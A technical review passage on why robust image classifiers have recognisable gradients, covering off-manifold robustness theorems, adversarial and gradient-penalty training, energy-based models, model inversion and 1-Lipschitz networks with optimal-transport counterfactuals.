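Srinivas and colleagues looked for a property that would explain why robust networks have recognisable gradients. They call a classifier off-manifold robust if small random changes to an image affect its output mostly through the part of the change that lies along the data manifold. Their first theorem is that this property is equivalent to having a gradient that lies mostly along the manifold.

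The proof starts from the fact that a small random change u changes the output by about ∇f · u. If every component of u has standard deviation σ, the mean squared change is σ² times the squared length of the gradient. With only the off-manifold part of u, it is σ² times the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part. Dividing the second quantity by the first cancels σ² and leaves the off-manifold share of the squared gradient. That share is nine tenths for the two-pixel logit 2a − b, so off-manifold changes also account for nine tenths of the output's sensitivity to small noise.

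Dividing the logits by a constant doesn't affect this ratio, which makes it a better measure than the Lipschitz constant. But the theorem only shows that two descriptions of a classifier are equivalent, not why training would produce such a classifier. It is also exact only for infinitesimal changes. For larger ones, the result depends on how sharply the manifold curves. Gradient ascent has the same problem, because a straight step along a curved manifold leaves it. On a circle of radius 1, a step of 0.1 along the tangent ends 0.005 outside the circle, and later steps begin from there.

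Their second theorem concerns the best possible classifier. They divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which doesn't. In photographs of cats and dogs against unrelated backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. They assume slightly noisy data so that the classifier is well defined off the manifold. They prove that the gradient of the best classifier's log-probability lies entirely on the signal. The distractor cancels, as before, because they assume it contributes the same amount to every class's score.

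That cancellation needs a stronger condition than their definition provides. They define the distractor as a set of pixels whose distribution is the same for every label. Suppose images of the first class scatter around (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those of the second around (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with a standard deviation of 1 in each pixel. Either pixel alone has the same distribution in both classes, so the second pixel meets the definition of a distractor. But the two pixels tend to have the same sign in the first class and opposite signs in the second. At the image (1, 0), the gradient of the first class's log-probability is (0, 0.76), which lies entirely on the second pixel. The theorem holds if the distractor is also independent of the label once the signal is known, as an unrelated background is.

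Even then, the signal may not be what a person would choose. If most photographs of cows show grass, the grass is part of the signal. Srinivas and colleagues note that a dataset with many varied classes may have no distractor, since almost any background gives some information about the class. In that case the theorem implies only that the gradient lies along the data manifold. The theorem also doesn't cover logits. In the earlier example with an irrelevant background b, the best classifier's first logit has the gradient (1, 3) at the image (0, 0), which is mostly in the background direction.

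They offer two hypotheses about trained networks: people find gradients recognisable if and only if the gradients lie on the signal, and robust training produces such gradients. The second is surprising, because most robust training penalises sensitivity in all directions equally. Their explanation is that the penalty conflicts with accuracy only along the manifold, where a classifier needs some slope to tell the classes apart. The classifier can lose its off-manifold slope without becoming less accurate.

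The two-pixel functions a + c(a − b) all fit natural images equally well, so even a very weak penalty on the gradient's length is enough to select one. The shortest gradient is (0.5, 0.5), at c = −½, and it lies along the line of natural images. If we subtract (a² + b²)/2 as before, gradient ascent ends at (0.5, 0.5), where both pixels are equally bright, instead of at (2, −1). Srinivas and colleagues make this argument exact for linear models with a squared-error loss, using the standard result that a penalty on the weights confines them to the directions spanned by the training data.

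They have no such proof for deep networks, and they list this as a limitation. A penalty applied at the training images controls the gradient there and perhaps nearby, but gradient ascent from noise starts far from those images. Their evidence for trained networks comes from experiments, in which a moderate amount of robust training gave the most recognisable gradients and too much made them hard to recognise.

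### Stable gradients and the nearest boundary

Wang and colleagues studied whether someone can alter a heat map by changing the image slightly without affecting the classification. They first claim that limiting the output's steepness makes the gradient stable. But if L is the limit, the bound in their proof is 2L divided by the distance between the two images, which becomes arbitrarily large as the images get closer. This means only that two gradients of length at most L differ by at most 2L. The gradient can still change abruptly. For example, the function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero.

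Limiting curvature makes the gradient more stable. Wang and colleagues show that within a small distance δ of an image, the gradient changes by at most about δ times the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, are piecewise linear. The second derivatives of their logits are zero inside each piece and undefined at the edges, where the gradient jumps. Wang and colleagues therefore penalise the second derivatives of the loss, which is curved because of the softmax, but this penalty doesn't directly measure the jumps.

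In their attacks on a standard ImageNet network, SmoothGrad maps changed direction about half as much as plain gradient maps. Stability is useful if someone might tamper with an image, but it doesn't make a map correct, since a method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the gradient is perpendicular to the decision boundary at every image, and Wang, Fredrikson and Datta regard this perpendicular as the only faithful explanation. In a deep network, the gradient at an image may be unrelated to the nearby boundary. But they prove that if the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, it differs from the gradient at the nearest boundary point by at most λ times the distance to that point. For networks with one layer, they also prove that adding more noise during smoothing tightens a similar bound.

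This result requires the output to be the difference between the two competing logits, because that difference is zero on the boundary. A single logit's gradient need not be perpendicular to the boundary, even at points on it. In the example with the irrelevant background, the boundary is the line a = 0 and its perpendicular is (1, 0), but the first logit's gradient at (0, 0), which is on the boundary, is (1, 3).

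They also measured the distance between a logit's gradient at an image and its gradient at the closest boundary point that several attacks could find. The average distance was 59.96 for a standard CIFAR-10 network and 1.23 for a robust one. On ImageNet it fell from 8.48 to 0.41 in the robust network that did best. These distances are not divided by the length of the gradients, so dividing the standard CIFAR-10 network's logits by 49 would have produced the same drop. The smaller distances are therefore weak evidence that the gradients of robust networks point in a more accurate direction.

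Better alignment with the boundary also doesn't guarantee a recognisable picture. The smallest change that takes a standard network across its boundary is an adversarial perturbation, which usually looks like static. When Wang, Fredrikson and Datta used the gradient at the boundary to explain a standard ImageNet network, 47% of the resulting map's total weight fell inside the box around the object, the same as for the ordinary gradient. Averaging gradients along the path from the boundary to the image raised the share to 54%.

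### Predicting a function from its highest point

The results so far concern the gradient at a given image, whereas feature visualisation follows the gradient to a peak and shows only the input there. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) ask how much of a function a user can infer from its peak. They assume perfect optimisation, so the user sees the inputs where the function is highest and lowest and knows its value at both. The user must then predict the function's value at any other input.

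Guessing halfway between a function's lowest and highest values is never wrong by more than half the function's range. For most kinds of function, no method can guarantee a smaller error. The proof uses two functions that have their lowest and highest points in the same places. One stays at its minimum until halfway between those points and then rises to its maximum, while the other reaches its maximum by the halfway point and stays there. At the halfway point the two functions differ by their full range, so any single prediction is wrong by at least half the range for at least one of them.

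| What the user knows about the function | Error that no method can rule out, as a share of the range |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it is a neural network | 1/2 |
| It is piecewise linear, or it only ever rises or only ever falls | 1/2 |
| It is convex | at least 1/4 |
| It is linear with two or more inputs | up to 1/2 |
| It is linear with one input, or constant | 0 |

The result for linear functions comes from the limits on pixel values. It is surprising because a linear function has the same gradient everywhere. With pixels between 0 and 1, the functions 2a − b and a − 2b + 1 both have a maximum of 2 at (1, 0) and a minimum of −1 at (0, 1), but they differ at (1, 1), where the first equals 1 and the second equals 0. Geirhos and colleagues note that removing the pixel limits, or adding a penalty during gradient ascent, could solve this. With the penalty (a² + b²)/2 and no pixel limits,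 gradient ascent on 2a − b ends at (2, −1), which are the function's weights.

Knowing the Lipschitz constant L helps only if it is small. The two functions in the proof rise at twice the average slope between the lowest and highest points. If L is at least that large, both functions remain possible and the user gains nothing. This happens when the function's range, divided by the product of L and the distance between the two points, is ½ or less. At a ratio of 0.8, any two possible functions differ by at most a quarter of the range along the line between the points. At a ratio of 1, the function must be a straight slope along that line, but its values elsewhere can remain uncertain.

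Image classifiers are unlikely to meet this condition. Suppose the images with the highest and lowest probability for a class are 100 units apart. The Lipschitz constant then helps only if it is below 0.02, which means the probability can never change by more than 0.02 per unit of distance. If the probability drops by 0.5 anywhere over a distance of 10 units, the constant is at least 0.05, which is too large. Under a limit of 0.02, an image would have to change by at least 50 units for the probability to go from 0 to 1. The robust ImageNet network that did best in the comparison by Wang, Fredrikson and Datta was trained to resist changes of only up to 3 units.

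A limit on the gradient constrains the output for inputs close to the peak. If the slope is at most L, the output stays in the upper half of its range within a distance of range/(2L) of the peak. If the gradient is zero at the peak and changes by at most b per unit of distance, the output stays within e of its maximum for a distance of √(2e/b), or about 0.14 when e = 0.01 and b = 1. Whether this helps explain how the classifier labels photographs depends on how close the finished image is to any photograph.

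The theorem requires accurate predictions at every possible input, including static, whereas a faithful visualisation only has to show what matters for natural images. The result for trained networks is also limited, because Geirhos and colleagues count a network as trained if it is the best fit to some dataset, and their proof uses a different dataset for each of the two functions. Someone who knows what data the network learned from, and how accurate it is on similar images, can often rule out one of the functions. That is more than the theorem assumes, but the extra knowledge comes from the data and not from the visualisation.

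## Experiments that smooth the classifier by training

Several training methods keep a classifier's gradients small or make them change more slowly. Gradient ascent on the resulting networks often produces recognisable images, even without a penalty or filter to make the image look natural. But these methods also change the network, usually making it less accurate.

### Four training losses

Let ℓ(x, y) be the ordinary classification loss for the image x and its correct class y. Adversarial training replaces it with the highest loss within a distance ε of the image:

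max ℓ(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Projected gradient descent finds a damaging δ by taking a few gradient steps that raise the loss, moving the image back to within ε of the original whenever it goes too far. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the altered image. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used seven steps per image, with an ε of 3 for ImageNet and 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

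Changing an image by a small distance ε in the steepest direction raises the loss by about ε times the length of the loss gradient, so adversarial training favours short gradients. For example, the two-pixel functions a + c(a − b) can serve as the logit of one class, with the other class's logit fixed at 0. At the natural image (1, 1) they all equal 1, so the ordinary loss is 0.31. With ε = 0.3, the worst nearby image raises the loss to 0.54 when c = 1 and the logit's gradient is (2, −1), but only to 0.37 when c = −½ and the gradient is (0.5, 0.5), which lies along the line of natural images.

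A gradient-norm penalty targets the length directly:

ℓ(x, y) + λ‖∇f(x)‖²

Here f is one of the network's outputs and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, instead penalise the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the loss gradient. If every pixel may change by up to ε, that sum times ε is roughly the most the loss can rise. Their method therefore approximates adversarial training without computing an altered image.

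Training with noise minimises the average loss over noisy copies of each image, E ℓ(x + σn, y), where n is standard Gaussian noise. Randomised smoothing also averages the network's predictions over noisy copies when it classifies, which gives the smoothed function f_σ described earlier. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, give the resulting guarantee. If p₁ and p₂ are the two highest averaged probabilities, the decision stays the same within a distance of

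(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the distance is 0.64.

A related method keeps the ordinary loss and adds λ times the mean squared change in the output under noise. For small noise, the mean squared change is about σ² times the squared length of the gradient, so the method is almost the same as a gradient-norm penalty.

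Score matching trains the logit's gradient to equal the score of the real images in its class. The real score is unknown, but integration by parts removes it from the objective, leaving

E[tr ∇²z(x) + ½‖∇z(x)‖²]

The first term is the sum of the logit's second derivatives, and making it more negative gives the logit a peak near the training images. The second term is a gradient-norm penalty. For example, if the images have a single input with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the logit is −bx²/2, the objective is −b + 2b². This is lowest at b = ¼, the curvature of the true log-density. With the gradient term alone, the minimum would be at b = 0, where the logit is flat.

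Srinivas and Fleuret avoided computing second derivatives by estimating the objective's curvature term from the average change in the logit when they added a little noise to the image. Training was unstable because, with a finite set of images, the objective can keep falling as the density forms an ever sharper spike at each image. They added a small penalty on the square of the curvature term to prevent this.

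Adversarial training, training with noise, and penalizing the gradient of the loss all use losses that depend only on the class probabilities, so adding the same arbitrary function g(x) to every logit doesn't change them. Score matching and a penalty on the logit's own gradient do restrict g. Training with noise may still be related to score matching. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) differentiates the noisy training loss with respect to the amount of noise and finds an objective that involves aligning gradients, similar to one in score matching.

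### Smooth activations and the cost in accuracy

Gradient-norm penalties were thought to work poorly on large datasets, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced much of the problem to the ReLU. A ReLU network's gradient jumps between linear pieces, so gradient descent isn't guaranteed to work on a penalty that contains this gradient.

They replaced the ReLUs in a trained ResNet-50 with GeLUs or SiLUs, which are similar functions without the sharp corner, and briefly retrained the network. They then trained each version with the same penalty for 50 epochs. They measured robust accuracy as the share of ImageNet images that the network still classified correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, which could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range.

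| Training of the ResNet-50 | Activation | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-norm penalty | ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% |
| Adversarial training | ReLU | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| Adversarial training | GeLU | 59.3% | 32.6% |

The activation function had little effect on adversarial training. If a gradient-norm penalty fails on a ReLU network, the cause may therefore be a training problem, and the failure may be only weak evidence about small gradients in general.

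On a Swin transformer, a more modern architecture with smooth activations, ordinary training gave 84.2% accuracy but zero robust accuracy. The gradient-norm penalty lowered accuracy to 77.8% and raised robust accuracy to 51.6%, while adversarial training gave 77.2% and 56.1%. Increasing the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1.5 points.

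The average size of the loss gradient was about 100 times smaller in an adversarially trained Swin transformer than in a standard one. Training must have done more than rescale the logits, because robust accuracy also rose and rescaling can't make a decision harder to change.

### Images from robust classifiers

Santurkar and colleagues generated images with an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each class, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the training images and drew a blurry starting image from it. For ImageNet, they then took 60 steps of length 1 to lower the loss for that class, staying within 40 units of the starting image, about a tenth of the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one. The classifier was only 45% accurate, but many of the results were recognisable and detailed.

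They measured image quality with the Inception score and the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). The Inception score is high when a standard classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. On ImageNet, their images scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN (a leading image generator at the time) and 332 for real photographs. On CIFAR-10, their images scored 7.5, below a generator's 9.2. FID compares the hidden activations that generated and real images produce in a network, and lower values are better. On ImageNet, it was 36.0 for their images and 7.4 for BigGAN.

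Santurkar and colleagues offer a plausible reason why the two measures disagree. Their images are in effect adversarial examples, which often transfer between networks, so the images could make the judging classifier confident without looking more realistic. The FID is more reliable here, and by that measure the images are much worse than BigGAN's.

The starting image also contributes to the likeness. An image drawn from a Gaussian fitted to a class already has the class's typical colours and coarse layout. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that WEAT, a robust CIFAR-10 classifier, had an FID of 30.7 with starting images based on a principal component analysis, but 177.9 with the kind of starting image the paper used for other models. The weights were the same in both cases, so the FID of the finished images doesn't measure the classifier alone.

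Kaur and colleagues asked whether recognisable images depend on adversarial training. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise added, at a standard deviation of 0.5 for pixel values between 0 and 1. This noise moves a typical image by about 194 units. They took 300 steps, averaging the logit's gradient over 20 noisy copies of the current image at each step and again staying within 40 units of the starting image.

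The images resembled the chosen class but often lacked overall coherence. One image of a solar dish, for example, contained several overlapping dishes. The changes tended to be features scattered over the image when the noise was weaker (σ = 0.25) and a single object when it was stronger (σ = 1). Images from an adversarially trained network also resembled the chosen class, but those from a standard network did not.

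This is good evidence that adversarial training is not essential, although Kaur and colleagues judged the images only by eye. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of training on noise and averaging gradients during the climb. Using one noisy copy per step instead of 20 made the images only slightly less developed, but each step drew fresh noise, so the climb still averaged over hundreds of copies. Kaur and colleagues also didn't try the same averaging on a network trained without noise.

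### Scores from an independent classifier

Srinivas and Fleuret trained versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and ran gradient ascent on a class's logit from random inputs. They measured how often a separately trained classifier assigned the results to the intended class, rather than judging them by eye. One version was trained with the opposite of score matching. That opposite objective rewards a higher sum of second derivatives, up to a limit, and so moves the implicit density away from the real one.

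| Training | Accuracy on real images | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |

The network in the last row classified real images better than the score-matched one, but the independent classifier recognised less than a quarter as many of its generated images. Classification performance is therefore a poor predictor of how recognisable a network's generated images will be.

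The standard network scored 59.5%, far above the 1% expected from guessing, even though its images were noisy. Srinivas and Fleuret describe none of the four sets as realistic. Patterns that transfer between networks could explain the score, as they could the Inception scores above. A high score therefore means that the image contains something another classifier associates with the class, even if a person cannot see it.

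Gradient-norm training did better than score matching in this comparison, which surprised the researchers because only score matching is designed to match the real density. The ranking is uncertain, though, partly because they tested only one strength of the gradient-norm penalty. When they varied the settings for score matching, the best version scored 85.6%, with an accuracy of 75.4%. Another scored only 40.7%, worse than the standard network, but reducing the weight of its stabilising penalty tenfold raised the score to 73.4%.

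Score matching and the gradient-norm penalty also reduced the standard network's tendency to assign noisy photographs a higher density than clean ones, while the opposite of score matching increased it. These results and the recognition scores support the paper's hypothesis that gradients look more structured when the implicit density is closer to the real one. However, these results don't explain why penalizing the gradient norm should improve the density. One possible reason is that the penalty mainly removes slopes that lead away from the data manifold.

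### Likeness peaks before robustness does

Srinivas and colleagues tested that explanation by training ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with different methods and at many strengths, using ten random seeds for each setting. They needed a reference for what a gradient should look like, and took it from a diffusion model. If D(x, σ) is the model's estimate of the clean image behind a noisy input x, the score is

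(D(x, σ) − x) / σ²

This points from the input towards the cleaner image. They compared it with the classifier's gradient using LPIPS, which measures visual similarity by comparing the activations two images produce in AlexNet.

They also estimated the data manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and reconstructs it. It gave 128 directions along the manifold at each image, out of 3,072 in total. They could then compare how much the classifier's output changed under random changes of the same size along the manifold and away from it. As the strength of the training increased, the networks passed through three regimes:

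- With weak robustness, the output was more sensitive to changes away from the manifold than along it. Accuracy was high, but the gradient looked little like the diffusion model's score.
- With what they call Bayes-aligned robustness, sensitivity away from the manifold had fallen below sensitivity along it, which had barely changed. The gradient looked most like the score here, and the networks were still accurate.
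- With excessive robustness, sensitivity along the manifold fell as well. Accuracy dropped steeply and the likeness declined.

The same pattern appeared with adversarial training, gradient-norm penalties and randomised smoothing. This fits the argument that a penalty first removes slopes the classifier doesn't need, and only later those it uses to tell the classes apart. On 64-by-64 ImageNet photographs, likeness and accuracy also fell together in the most strongly trained networks. The pre-trained networks tested on full-size ImageNet showed only the rise, but none of them was excessively robust.

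The choice of reference limits what this result shows. Srinivas and colleagues use a diffusion model's score, which is the gradient of the log density of images, in place of an ideal classifier's gradient. They list this substitution as a limitation and justify it by noting that both gradients lie along the same manifold. They also chose the diffusion model's noise levels beforehand to make its score look as good as possible, so the reference is biased towards readable pictures.

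The main CIFAR-10 comparison used the summed gradients of all ten logits, which is a complication because the sum of the logits can change without affecting any class probability. But the pattern was the same when only the predicted class's logit was used and compared with a class-conditional diffusion model, so the result doesn't depend on summing the logits.

### Training the implicit density

A classifier can also learn to generate images as part of its training. Grathwohl and colleagues called their version a joint energy-based model, or JEM. Its loss is

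−log p(y | x) − log p(x)

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second can't be computed directly because of the unknown constant Z, but its gradient with respect to the weights can be estimated. At each training step, the procedure uses approximate Langevin sampling to draw images from the network's current density. It then adjusts the weights to raise log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) at real photographs and lower it at the sampled images. To save time, it continues earlier sampling runs instead of starting new ones, though this makes training less stable.

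On CIFAR-10 the model was 92.9% accurate and the images it generated had an FID of 38.4. A standard network of the same type was 95.8% accurate, but most of that gap came from removing batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations using other images in the batch. Without it, the standard network reached 93.6%, so learning the density lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

In the same experiments, image quality and classification accuracy were only loosely connected. An earlier energy-based model, IGEBM, had almost the same FID, 37.9, but an accuracy of only 49.1%. When Grathwohl and colleagues trained their network on the density of images given the class, without the separate classification term, accuracy fell to 30.1% and the FID rose to 61.8. This version's Inception score of 6.4 was still well above those of two other hybrid models that classified about 70% of images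 correctly.

JEM was not very robust. Jiang and colleagues measured its accuracy under AutoAttack at 4.3%, and proposed a method called EB-JDAT that combines energy-based and adversarial training. They write x̃ for an altered version of a photograph and train the network to maximise

log p(y | x̃, x) + log p(x̃ | x) + log p(x)

The first term trains the network to classify altered images correctly. For the second, the procedure searches near each photograph for a low-density image, then adjusts the weights to bring that image's density closer to the photograph's. The third is the density term from JEM.

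| CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.9% | 4.3% | 38.4 |
| Strongest earlier energy-based model compared | 96.0% | 29.6% | 17.4 |
| EB-JDAT | 90.4% | 66.3% | 27.4 |

The most robust of these models did not make the best images, so robustness and image quality don't always rise together. Removing terms from the loss also affected the two differently. In a simpler version of EB-JDAT, training with the classification term alone gave an accuracy of 89.0%, a robust accuracy of 63.0% and an FID of 173.5. Adding the second term reduced the FID to 42.6 but changed accuracy by less than one point and robust accuracy by less than two. Part of the improvement in FID may come from greater stability, because training with the classification term alone collapsed after 41 epochs.

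An energy-based model's loss directly rewards images that resemble the training data, so realistic samples from it mainly show that training worked. They are better evidence of what an adversarially trained classifier has learned, because adversarial training does not reward realism.

### Recovering faces from a trained network

Model inversion is an attack that tries to reconstruct a recognisable face of someone in a network's training photographs. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) found in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* that more robust networks tend to reveal more recognisable faces. When they adapted the attack and used a robust classifier as the judge, a formula based on ordinary and robust accuracy predicted the recovery rate fairly well across 13 training methods and privacy defences (pseudo-R² of 0.74, where 1 is the maximum).

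The recognition rate depended strongly on which classifier judged the reconstructions. For one adversarially trained network, a standard classifier recognised the intended person in 43.0% of the reconstructions, while an adversarially trained classifier did so in 90.1% of the same images. The recognition rates on CIFAR-100 could also depend on the judging classifier. The attack uses an image generator that produces realistic faces whatever network it targets, so the finding concerns whose face the network reveals, not how realistic the picture is.

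### Likeness to the data and reliance on it

All of these scores compare generated images or gradients with real images, or with another network's outputs for them. None measures which parts of a photograph the classifier relies on. Srinivas and Fleuret came closer to measuring this. They ranked each photograph's pixels by gradient size, replaced the lowest-ranked ones with the image's average value, and recorded how much accuracy fell. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall little, because the network doesn't need the removed pixels.

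They then used the gradients of all four CIFAR-100 networks to choose pixels for the standard network. The gradients of the score-matched network and the one with a gradient-norm penalty ranked pixels for the standard network better than its own gradients did. This could be useful in practice, but it counts against reading a gradient as a description of the network it came from. The smoother networks' gradients probably mark the object in the photograph, which matters to any accurate classifier. The standard network's own gradient describes its response to tiny changes, which may be a poor guide to its response when many pixels are removed.

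A gradient can also look like the image for reasons unrelated to the class. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the size of the gradient correlated positively with the edges in an image for robust networks (about 0.56) and negatively for standard ones (−0.45). They then trained a network to point its logit gradients towards a map of the edges, with no penalty on their length. It reached 76.8% accuracy and 35.0% robust accuracy, while the standard network's robust accuracy was zero. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, had earlier trained gradients to resemble images of the class, which also made classifiers more robust, mostly on small datasets.

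These experiments show that shaping the gradient to be readable also changes how the network behaves. But an edge map depends only on the photograph, so it is the same for every class. A gradient that traces every outline in a street scene doesn't show whether the network recognises a car by its wheels or by the road.

Generated images can suggest what to test. Santurkar and colleagues trained a robust classifier to distinguish horses from zebras, then used it to turn zebras into horses. The results were implausible, and the network appeared to associate horses with blue sky. Its training limited the largest change to any pixel. A network trained with a limit on the total distance between the original and altered images gave more convincing horses. The sky could be a cue the first network relied on, or a feature of the training photographs that raised the horse score but rarely changed the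 answer. Telling these apart would require changing the sky in real photographs and checking whether the network's answers change.

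## Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

Adversarial training and gradient penalties act only on and near the training images, so a network's gradient can still be steep elsewhere. Building a limit on the gradient's size into the layers makes it hold for every possible input, including the noise from which gradient ascent often starts. A theorem for one family of these networks also gives the gradient's direction. At the optimum of a particular loss, the gradient at each image lies along the line between that image and a counterpart in the other class.

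### Layers that never stretch distances

A network applies its layers one after another, so its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. If no layer increases the distance between two inputs, neither does the network, and its constant is at most 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of work on such networks. The ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and its constant is W's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch an input.

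The simplest fix is to divide W by its largest singular value, but this weakens the signal in other directions. Suppose a layer doubles one input and halves another. Dividing by 2 leaves the first input unchanged and shrinks the second to a quarter, and ten such layers would shrink it about a million times. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because all their singular values are 1. One common procedure makes a matrix nearly orthogonal by repeatedly replacing each singular value s with s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.

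The ReLU also loses part of the signal, since it sets negative values to zero. Many 1-Lipschitz networks instead use GroupSort, which sorts the activations within small groups. For example, it turns (3, −1) into (−1, 3). Sorting only changes the order, so it preserves the gradient's norm.

A training penalty can also push W towards orthogonality, but it trades off against the classification loss, and W may never become orthogonal. Stricter methods compute W from unrestricted parameters with a formula whose output always satisfies the limit, or update W only within the set of orthogonal matrices during training.

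Once the Lipschitz constant is known, a single evaluation of the network gives a distance within which no change to the image can alter the decision. On one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues found that a standard ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 between its top two logits, but a change of size about 0.07 was enough to erase it. With a 1-Lipschitz network, the decision on the same image was guaranteed to hold for changes of size up to about 0.24.

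The guarantee is reliable only if the code that computes it is correct. The usual method for estimating the largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early overstates the safe distance. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of one certification method that found exploitable errors in its reference code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of a set of test digits, though attacks succeeded within the supposedly safe distance.

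### The optimal-transport loss

Rescaling the logits showed that a Lipschitz constant of 1 doesn't determine which way the gradient points. In *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) combine the Lipschitz limit with a loss that does determine the direction. The loss comes from optimal transport, the problem of turning one distribution into another while moving its contents the shortest average distance. By a classical theorem, this distance equals the largest difference a 1-Lipschitz function can have between its average outputs on the two distributions.

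*Wasserstein GAN* (2017) had used this theorem to train image generators. Its critic, a network that scores real and generated images, is trained to maximize the gap between their average scores. In a test with two Gaussian distributions, the critic's gradient remained useful everywhere, while an ordinary discriminator separated the two so sharply that its gradient gave no reliable guidance.

A function that maximises this gap can still be a poor classifier, so the loss that Serrurier and colleagues use adds a hinge term. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, the network f minimises

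E₋f(x) − E₊f(x) + λ E max(0, m − y f(x))

E₊ and E₋ are averages over the positive and negative classes, and the sign of f(x) gives the decision. The first two terms widen the gap between these averages. The hinge term penalises any image that is misclassified or whose output is within the margin m of zero.

The two-pixel example shows how this loss selects a gradient. Suppose the positive class contains only the bright image (1, 1) and the negative class only the dark image (−1, −1). Dividing 2a − b by √5 gives it a gradient of length 1, and its outputs for the two images then differ by 0.89. The function (a + b)/√2 also has a gradient of length 1, but its outputs differ by 2.83. This equals the distance between the images, so no 1-Lipschitz function can produce a larger difference. The loss therefore favours the gradient (0.71, 0.71), which lies along the line of natural images.

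The first theorem generalises this example. At the optimum, the output changes between an image x and its transport partner z by exactly the distance between them. A function whose slope never exceeds 1 can only do that by changing at a slope of exactly 1 along the whole straight line. For an image of the positive class, the gradient at x therefore points directly away from z, and

z = x − t∇f(x), with t = ‖x − z‖

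For the negative class, t has the opposite sign.

The second theorem concerns the decision boundary. If the network classifies x and z correctly, its output has opposite signs at the two images. Starting from a positive x, the output falls by 1 per unit of distance, so it reaches zero after a distance of f(x). No boundary point can be closer, because the output can't fall any faster. The nearest boundary point is therefore

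x − f(x)∇f(x)

at a distance of |f(x)|. In the example, f(1, 1) is 1.41, and moving that far against the gradient leads to (0, 0), on the boundary. Moving 2.83 leads to the dark image.

The same movement first produces the smallest adversarial example and then continues towards an actual member of the other class. Serrurier and colleagues therefore call the result a counterfactual explanation, an image showing what would have to change for the classifier to decide differently. In a standard network, the smallest adversarial change usually doesn't lead towards any particular image.

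### What trained networks satisfy only roughly

Both theorems describe the exact minimum of the loss, which training only approaches. The second also requires perfect accuracy. The paper derives perfect accuracy from a minimum distance between the classes and a small enough margin, but λ must also be large enough. For example, suppose each image has a single input, x. Nine tenths of the negative class lie at 0 and the rest at 2, while nine tenths of the positive class lie at 3 and the rest at 1. With m = 0.5 and λ = 5, the function x − 1.5 has a loss of −2.1 and misclassifies a tenth of each class. Every function that classifies all the images correctly has a higher loss, above −1.9.

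The hinge term also changes the transport problem by letting the plan weight some images more than others. The partner z may therefore differ from the one that plain transport between the two classes would assign.

The gradient gives the direction of the partner but not the distance to it. *Trust the Critics* (2021), which generates images by following the gradients of critics, warns that a step can therefore overshoot its target. Serrurier and colleagues compute their published counterfactual images as x − t f(x)∇f(x) with t above 1, and for some face attributes they set t to 5, 10 or 20. In theory t = 1 reaches the boundary, and a larger t is safe only if the step does not go past the partner.

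Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022), in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, tested how closely the gradients of trained networks match a known transport direction. They took images from a generator and moved each one along a line on which a chosen 1-Lipschitz function has a slope of exactly 1, so they knew the correct gradient. On 64-by-64 faces, networks trained with a gradient penalty had a cosine similarity to the correct gradient above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. Networks in which each weight matrix was divided by its largest singular value did notably worse. Orthogonal layers with GroupSort did about as well as the penalty on data with up to 128 dimensions, but were not included in the comparison on images. None of the methods computed the transport distance accurately in high dimensions.

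This supports the claim about direction more than the claim about distance. But the networks had no hinge term. The known function for each set of images also had only 1 or 16 centres, and the difference between real classes is probably more complicated.

### Digits, faces and ImageNet

Serrurier and colleagues trained networks with orthogonalised layers and GroupSort activations on several datasets. Following the gradient turned MNIST's handwritten digits into other digits, such as a 0 into a 5. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labelled attributes, it opened or closed mouths and added moustaches or hats. The researchers judged these changes by eye.

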